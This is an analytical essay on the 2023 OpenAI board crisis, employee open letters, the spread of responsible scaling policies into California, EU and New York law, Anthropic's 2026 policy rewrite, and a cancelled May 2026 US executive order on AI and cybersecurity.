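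By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival whose leaders had worked at OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over the leadership, that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

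On Sunday, D'Angelo tried to find terms for Altman's return that the board would accept, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, turned them down. Murati had already used her new post to rehire Altman. The board said publicly that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman asked her how the talks were going.

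By Monday morning the staff were signing a letter that threatened to resign en masse and join the new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman were to lead. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal. Within days more than 750 employees had signed, roughly 97% of a workforce that newspapers put at about 770.

Like Murati, Shear could not make the board's decision last. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from that month. His tenure ended on Tuesday, November 21, when the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman gave up their seats.

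### What the testimony changed

The depositions describe a longer and more ordinary dispute about oversight than many outsiders first imagined. With only the word "candid" to explain the dismissal, many had guessed at a dangerous scientific breakthrough or a secret scandal. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published excerpts in which McCauley agreed with a lawyer's list of six incidents. For example, Altman had not told the board before ChatGPT's release, and had wrongly said that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. He had also delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board. At the trial, Altman denied the central charge and spoke of misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

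The testimony also weakens the board's case in one respect, because Sutskever had taken much of his evidence from Murati and had not checked it with the people it concerned. He admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. His memo named colleagues the directors might want to speak to, but he knew of no discussion about contacting them. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

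Murati appeared to be Altman's most senior defender in 2023, but her part looks very different now. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She gave him most or all of the screenshots in the memo. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board had been a significant factor in its decision, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team this. Murati stood by her criticisms but said they were purely about management.

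The staff letter was also less spontaneous than it looked. In his exchange with Murati on Sunday and Monday, Altman asked whether it was time to send it to the board. She thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. A few hours later she told a Microsoft executive that Sutskever had signed "our petition" and that the board was close to resigning. Altman, whose own job was at stake, was therefore helping to decide when to use the letter, along with Murati, the company's most senior remaining executive. This does not mean that either of them invented the employees' anger.

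### Why the right to dismiss did not give control

Nobody disputed that the directors had formal authority, and they used it even at the end. OpenAI's current chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. OpenAI's employees gained real authority because they could leave together, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model a subordinate gains it by knowing more than the superior.

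A company can usually survive the loss of one engineer, because colleagues know the work and can train a replacement. If nearly all the engineers leave in the same week, few remain to do the training. The board would have kept the name, the contracts and the right to give orders, but almost nobody would have been left to carry out those orders. The employees could probably have continued much of their work at Microsoft, which had computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

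Some directors were prepared to lose the company. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. The threat of collapse therefore had little force against these directors. But Microsoft's offer meant that if the board refused to give in, OpenAI's staff would stay together and keep building powerful AI under Altman at a for-profit corporation, where the nonprofit's board would have no say.

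Toner's testimony fits this reading. She said the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The offer also made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees" and to keep recruiters from poaching them. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).

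Short accounts of the episode tend to name one cause. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned after employees protested, while Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that he returned after Microsoft offered everyone a job. Dahl's measure shows why it is hard to divide the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board would have reinstated Altman with probability 0.1 if there had been neither a letter nor an offer, 0.2 with only the offer, 0.4 with only the letter and 0.9 with both. The letter's effect given the offer is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the offer's effect given the letter is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. These add up to 1.2, although the two together raised the probability by only 0.8, because each made the other more effective. Toner's testimony suggests that the real letter and offer also reinforced each other.

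Microsoft had no right to choose OpenAI's new directors, but it influenced the choice. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible members and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described their input as suggestions. He proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the board's problem. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in that field.

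### How a few signatures can become 750

Collective exit is powerful only if many people join, and few will want to go first. An employee who threatens to resign alone may simply lose her job. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 99 in a group of 100 will join only after everyone else.

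Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to sign, two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have signed.

If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else's stayed the same, the letter would end with only one signature. The employee with a threshold of 0 would sign, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to sign first.

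The average threshold in the two groups is almost the same, 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. An observer who saw only the results would wrongly conclude that the first workforce was united and that the second was content apart from one employee. In Granovetter's model, therefore, the number of people who act is not a reliable guide to a group's opinions.

It also shows how much one person's influence can depend on everyone else. If a manager persuades any one extra person in the second group to sign, the second signature is enough for the two people with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 people sign instead of just one. In the first group, the same persuasion doesn't change the outcome, because everyone was going to sign anyway.

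At OpenAI, several things probably lowered thresholds or made early support easier to see. Hundreds of employees posted hearts on social media for Altman's return, and many added the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Microsoft's offer made resigning less risky. Murati's signature showed others that they would not be defying senior management by signing. Toner thought Murati could have tipped the staff in either direction. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in this explanation, because it places part of the blame for the board's defeat on Murati. No one has measured the employees' thresholds, so the model can show that such a reversal was possible but not that it was likely.

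### Why the employees signed

Some signatories were surely loyal to Altman, and he and Brockman did what they could to encourage that loyalty. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what the men said.

Employees also had money at stake. While Microsoft was considering whom to hire, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying staff for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. An employee could expect to do well if Altman returned to OpenAI, and perhaps also if everyone moved to Microsoft, but might lose a lot of money if the board stayed and the company collapsed. It is unclear how many signatories knew about the proposed payments. At the 2026 trial one employee, Joshua Achiam, confirmed that his stake was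 worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). That figure indicates how large such stakes had become, but it isn't evidence of anyone's motives in 2023.

Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to separate the motives. He held about $4 billion in shares when he changed sides. He testified that he was not worried about losing them and that he acted because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He may well have been telling the truth, but keeping OpenAI intact also protected his shares.

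Distrust of the board also played a part. The signatories objected to how it had dismissed Altman, and the directors gave them little information to judge the decision by. Even Nadella and Shear, who had more access to the directors than most of the staff, could not get a clear explanation. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, which may explain why the board prepared so little. But a fuller explanation would not have won over everyone, since Murati signed even though she knew the reasons and had supplied many of them herself.

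Peer pressure is the hardest motive to document, since people rarely admit to it. Colleagues could see who had signed, as could managers who might soon be back in charge, and by Monday refusing to sign would have stood out, so 97% is likely to overstate the share of employees who felt strongly about Altman. It probably also overstates the share who would have left, because signing a threat takes less commitment than carrying it out, and the board had to decide without knowing how many would follow through.

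### Google and Project Maven

Google employees had used a milder form of pressure in 2018 to oppose the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

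The employees got most of what they had asked for, but Google's management kept the right to change the policy. Project Maven continued with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. In 2026 Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take over a military arrangement that Anthropic had refused because it would not let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand of the two companies' employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist. Employees who win a promise may have to fight for it again a few years later, when many of the original signatories have left and the contracts may be worth more.

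OpenAI's employees had a demand that was easier to enforce than a restriction on military work. The dispute ended once Altman was back and the directors had resigned, and a new board could not easily have dismissed him again. Someone has to keep defending a restriction on military work for as long as customers are willing to pay for an exception.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement about the automation of AI research. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to achieving it, and that society might need time to deal with the risks. They asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from that day, includes 1,134 signatories,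 267 of them anonymous.

The newsletter writer thezvi, an enthusiastic supporter of the letter, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare mechanisms for future coordination and were not calling for a change of pace now. Someone who thinks AI development should continue at full speed for several more years could sign the letter without contradiction.

The employees who asked for a slower pace addressed the government because they thought that no company could slow down alone without losing out to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. Whatever its rival does, a company gains 1 more by racing,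 so both race and end up with 2 each instead of 3. If a government could detect racing and impose a penalty of 2, slowing down would become the better choice for both. The penalty would work only if the government could detect racing reliably, which is one reason to develop the tools for that first.

The signatories did not threaten to leave, and the threat that worked at OpenAI would have been of little use to them. OpenAI's employees could put pressure on the board in 2023 because another company was eager to hire them to do the same work. People who want AI development to slow down everywhere gain nothing by moving to a competitor. They would have to stop working, probably without pay, while colleagues who disagreed carried on. The signatories were also a much smaller share of the workforce than OpenAI's signatories had been, since Google alone has well over 100,000 employees.

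The employees who signed were not rebelling against their employers either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of its other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist by then was Pachocki, who had been among the first to leave in protest at Altman's dismissal. These people have formal authority inside their companies but none over American policy. At Anthropic, at least, junior employees took little risk in signing a statement that their chief executive supported. Employees who were still worried could remain anonymous. The executives' names may have drawn attention to the statement, but they make it harder to tell what the employees added, since the companies could have asked the government for the same thing themselves.

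The first responses came from the industry. Within a day the list had grown to 1,224 names, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, thezvi reported. By August 2 the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatories. Altman said on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The statement may have influenced his remark, but the remark came only a day later and his chief scientist had signed, so the idea was already familiar to OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support could make it easier for Washington to agree, because officials would not have to overcome the companies' opposition. But the signatories had asked for an international effort with American backing, which an AI company's endorsement cannot provide.

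## How a nonprofit's template for safety policies entered law

In September 2023 ARC Evals, a small research group at a California nonprofit, published advice on how AI companies should write safety policies. The group, now an independent organisation called METR, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and had no authority over any company or legislature. Two years later California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a policy much like the ones ARC Evals described, and the European Union and New York adopted similar rules. But ARC Evals had also wanted companies to promise to stop development if the dangers became too great for their safeguards, and neither the California law nor the New York law requires that.

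### The template of 2023

ARC Evals called its proposal a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable than any before them. A more general term is frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of such a policy. The company sets limits, which are test results that would indicate further scaling is unsafe. It describes the protections it relies on and how it will evaluate its models early enough to get a warning. It plans a response, and must be "prepared to pause further capability improvements" until its protections are strong enough. It also provides for accountability, which includes letting outsiders check and criticise what it does.

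Suppose tests show that a model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon. The company would need safeguards that reliably stop users from getting such help before it could release the model, even to its own staff. It would also need enough security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, before it could develop further models with the same capability.

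ARC Evals allowed one exception. If a company thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, it might in some scenarios continue scaling. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

The group credited Paul Christiano, founder of its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with much of the content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the wording. It is harder to establish who influenced whom, because the template came out after its first adopters had acted. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy is dated September 19, a week before ARC Evals published. Earlier that month, the California state senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 294, an outline of a bill that would make companies "practice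 responsible scaling" and disclose their planned responses to any dangers they found. His office had consulted ARC about it, according to the press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

ARC Evals had been consulting several parties before Anthropic released its first policy, though the dates alone might suggest that it copied the company. It cited Wiener, Anthropic and a British minister as having already discussed the idea. Because the consultations were private, it is unclear how much of Anthropic's first policy came from ARC Evals and how much from the company's own staff.

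### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic divided its policy into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. More capable models required stricter safeguards. The company defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

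OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded risks from low to critical and ruled out further development of any model whose risk would still be critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" and tests meant to give early warning of them. If its safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause work or take other precautions.

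Anthropic (2026) claims that its own policy encouraged these two, which it says appeared "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. The British government was also pressing companies to act. In September 2023 the technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park, and they did so on October 27. On the same day, a month after ARC Evals published its idea, the government recommended it as "responsible capability scaling", which it called "a new framework for managing frontier AI risk" (*Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists it first among nine practices.

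In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy archived by AGORA, contains all the main parts of the template. The companies would set thresholds at which risks "would be deemed intolerable", assess whether their models had crossed them and decide in advance how to respond if they had. In extreme cases, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The British and South Korean governments announced the text without naming its drafters, so how much METR contributed to the wording is unknown.

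The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. The companies had promised to publish their policies by the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the eight signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

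### The advantage of writing the first draft

In 1978, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal worked out how much someone can gain by setting the agenda, that is, by controlling the proposal that others vote on. Suppose AI rules differ only in strictness. The status quo is 0, meaning no rules, and a legislature would most like rules at 4. The legislature can accept or reject a proposal but cannot amend it.

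The legislature picks whichever option is closer to 4. It accepts a proposal at 7, which is 3 points away, because having no rules is 4 points away. It becomes indifferent only at 8, so a drafter who wants the strictest possible rules can get almost 8, about twice what the legislature wanted. A drafter who wants weak rules can propose 1, which the legislature will also accept because it is better than nothing.

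This power shrinks as the status quo improves. If existing law stood at 3, the legislature would reject anything above 5. In 2023 hardly any laws covered frontier AI, so the first drafters had a lot of freedom in what they could propose.

The model is still an imperfect fit, because nobody had to accept or reject ARC Evals' template as written. The companies wrote their own versions, and legislators amended their bills many times. A legislature that can amend a proposal without effort will move it to its ideal, 4, whatever the drafter wrote. But amendments take time and expertise. If rewriting a draft is as bad for the legislature as an outcome 1.5 points from its ideal, it will leave any draft between 2.5 and 5.5 unchanged. The drafter's advantage therefore depends on how hard the text is to replace, and in 2023 few people knew how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

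A draft can also make a choice that nobody later tries to change. In May 2023 Sam Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models, which would have let officials decide what was safe. Under the template, the developer writes its own thresholds, and the later texts kept that arrangement even where they changed much else. ARC Evals regarded this as an interim stage. It hoped that governments would eventually require tests and restrict dangerous models, and it expected outsiders to demand higher standards than companies set for themselves.

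### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists had influenced government rules in a similar way in the 1970s. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms into what is called recombinant DNA, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

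They graded experiments by estimated risk and matched each grade with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They advised against the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The organisers treated this as a problem of laboratory safety and largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that followed the same approach.

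The guidelines applied only to federally funded research, and some people outside the field wanted a wider debate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and stopped the riskier experiments there for several months. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none.

Like the rules written at Asilomar, ARC Evals' template matches grades of precaution to grades of danger and concentrates on catastrophes. It does not address jobs, copyright or the concentration of economic power. The scientists at Asilomar were largely writing rules for their own work, while ARC Evals was writing for companies that it had consulted but was not part of.

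### From voluntary policies to law

Wiener's next bill, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts, which came out in June 2025 and recommended more transparency.

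Wiener's third attempt, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, assessments, safeguards and response to serious incidents. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

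The opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are the clearest evidence that voluntary policies influenced the law. In them, the California Legislature declared that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The law made the frameworks mandatory. ARC Evals had hoped for something like this in 2023, when it described company policies as practice for later regulation.

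However, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for frameworks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer must describe how it deals with dangerous capabilities but does not have to promise a pause. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

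The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Sponsors in California often help write bills, but it is unclear who wrote which clause of this one. The committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report as inspirations, but not METR. Any influence METR had probably came through the companies' policies and Wiener's first bill, on which ARC had advised.

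The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and several outside groups claim some credit for it. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework with risk tiers and tests, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. The code comes closer than the American laws to ARC Evals' original proposal, though each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

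GovAI calls the companies' frameworks a foundation for California's law, New York's law and the EU's AI Act. This overstates their influence on the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, more than two years before the first framework. The claim is more plausible for the Code. In August 2025 METR in turn based a new model policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code and only secondarily on its own comparison of company policies.

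New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, SB 53, and the final version lacks the ban. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) had already noted that SB 53 mirrored New York's bill, so the two states seem to have borrowed from each other.

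| Text | Thresholds, tests and planned responses | Promise to stop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' template, 2023 | Recommended | Recommended, with an exception | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promised | Promised "in the extreme" | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Required of signatories | Required if the company judges the risk unacceptable | A way to show compliance with the AI Act |
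| SB 53, 2025 | Developer must describe its own | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, final version | Developer must describe its own | None | From January 2027 |

### Whether the companies adopted what suited them

Companies may instead have adopted the template because it required little of them and might keep stricter rules away. On the scale used above, a company that prefers rules at 2 and expects the legislature to impose 7 would accept a voluntary policy at 5 to prevent the 7, so its acceptance would not show that ARC Evals had persuaded it.

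Some evidence suggests that the template competed with demands for a pause, at least for the attention of people concerned about AI risk. In an early version, ARC Evals promised policies that "aren't unduly burdensome and don't prevent development when it's safe". The group revised the text in October 2023 after readers worried that people would see such policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate pause. It added that the policies are not meant to replace regulation, "now or in the future". The readers had some reason to worry. That month an Anthropic researcher argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, and that good scaling policies were the concrete first step they lacked.

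The companies were also less keen on laws than on voluntary policies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, but remained wary of broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. A year later Anthropic backed SB 53, which would add less work for it because it already published most of what the bill required.

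But if companies hoped to prevent legislation, they failed in both states. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even SB 53, and three other business associations would accept it only with amendments. These groups would have had little reason to fight a law their members regarded as harmless. ARC also does not seem to have designed the template to prevent legislation, since Christiano publicly supported making such policies compulsory when Wiener introduced SB 294.

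Anthropic says its policy also changed what it did. To meet the third safety level, by the company's account, it built filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It might have built some of the filters anyway to avoid a scandal, but a policy adopted only for show would not have required them.

The companies' interests probably explain the rules' form better than their existence. Legislators in several places wanted to act on AI with or without a template. The companies could accept having to publish documents they wrote themselves, and fought harder against audits, large penalties and bans on release. A promise to pause was potentially the most expensive part of the template, so the best test of a company's commitment is what it did when it might soon have had to keep that promise.

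### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

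Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

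The first reason is a serious problem for the original idea, which depends on a company knowing when it has reached a limit. ARC Evals warned in 2023 that the science of testing for such limits was very new and might not become reliable enough. It also foresaw the pressure from competitors, so it included an exception. But a company using that exception would have had to declare that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels where this question would arise. It argued that the alternative, defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, would have undermined the policy's spirit.

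A company would have acted much the same whether it had adopted the pledge sincerely and found it unworkable or had never meant to keep it, so the rewrite is not enough to tell which account is right. But it shows how little protection a voluntary promise offers. ARC Evals had influenced the text, but Anthropic kept the formal authority to change it. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the new version four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

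### What the laws still require

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but it did not prevent the change. Under the law, a large developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also says that it meets the legal requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its famous policy may not be the one the law requires it to follow.

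A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the rule covers, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI. The penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a new model.

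The law is stronger on information. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who are responsible for managing such risks for warning about a catastrophic one. A company can lower its standards if it announces the change, but it breaks the law if it keeps a strict policy on its website and ignores it.

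European officials have more power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that signed the Code can still write lenient criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question whether those criteria satisfy the AI Act.

In 2024, Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Nobody can enforce that promise, and the commitments allow signatories to change their approach as the science develops if they give their reasons in public.

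## The telephone calls that stopped an executive order in May 2026

ARC Evals' ideas took two years to reach a California statute, but in May 2026 opponents of a milder federal measure seem to have stopped it in less than a day, mostly by telephone. President Donald Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the afternoon of May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to unnamed officials, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's "AI and crypto czar", had called Trump that morning to object. Trump signed almost the same order on June 2.

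### Mythos and the weeks of drafting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with such a model might break into banks or hospitals, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

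Before Mythos, the Trump administration had mostly removed rules on AI. Afterward, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as one of several disputes among Trump's advisers.

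National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and his office began working with the large AI companies at the end of April. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and said what they would not accept, and a government lawyer asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements before the meetings. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays these details from Politico, which cites an unnamed source. The same source said that the order skipped the inter-agency process, in which departments formally comment on a draft. Kahn, however, reports that officials from several departments negotiated over the language for weeks. Both accounts may be right if the departments argued informally. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to lead the testing of models, while Bessent was already leading much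 of the response to Mythos.

### What the order would have done

Most of the unsigned draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, concerned the government's own computers. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Section 3, the disputed part, required agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide using classified tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom they would choose together. The section explicitly did not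 authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on May 20 that the order would not specify what to do with a model that failed.

The scheme would have extended an existing practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by a Washington research institute, therefore casts doubt on whether the order changed much in practice. The order mainly added the NSA and other security agencies, which have classified information and expertise in cyberattacks that the Commerce Department's testers may lack.

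### The calls and the cancellation

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. Sacks began raising objections that night. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Some executives were already flying to Washington when the White House called off the event.

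Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Asked the next day whether technology executives had complained to him, he told Politico, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself."

Accounts disagree about Elon Musk, who runs xAI and SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. On the day of the cancellation, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men, as well as Sacks, had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied on X that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

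The Washington Post's account, reprinted in *Silicon override* (2026), supports both versions. It opens with the claim that calls from industry leaders helped persuade Trump not to sign. Later, one source gives a more exact sequence, in which Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, and then told his staff that the order could not move forward. This sequence fits the two denials. If it is correct, Musk and Zuckerberg did not cause the cancellation, because their calls came too late to meet Dahl's condition about timing. They may still have helped turn a short postponement into a longer one.

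| Claim | Who makes it | Response or conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump disliked parts of the order | Trump, on record | None |
| Sacks called on Thursday morning and "derailed" the order | An unnamed White House official, quoted by Cai and colleagues | Sacks did not respond to them |
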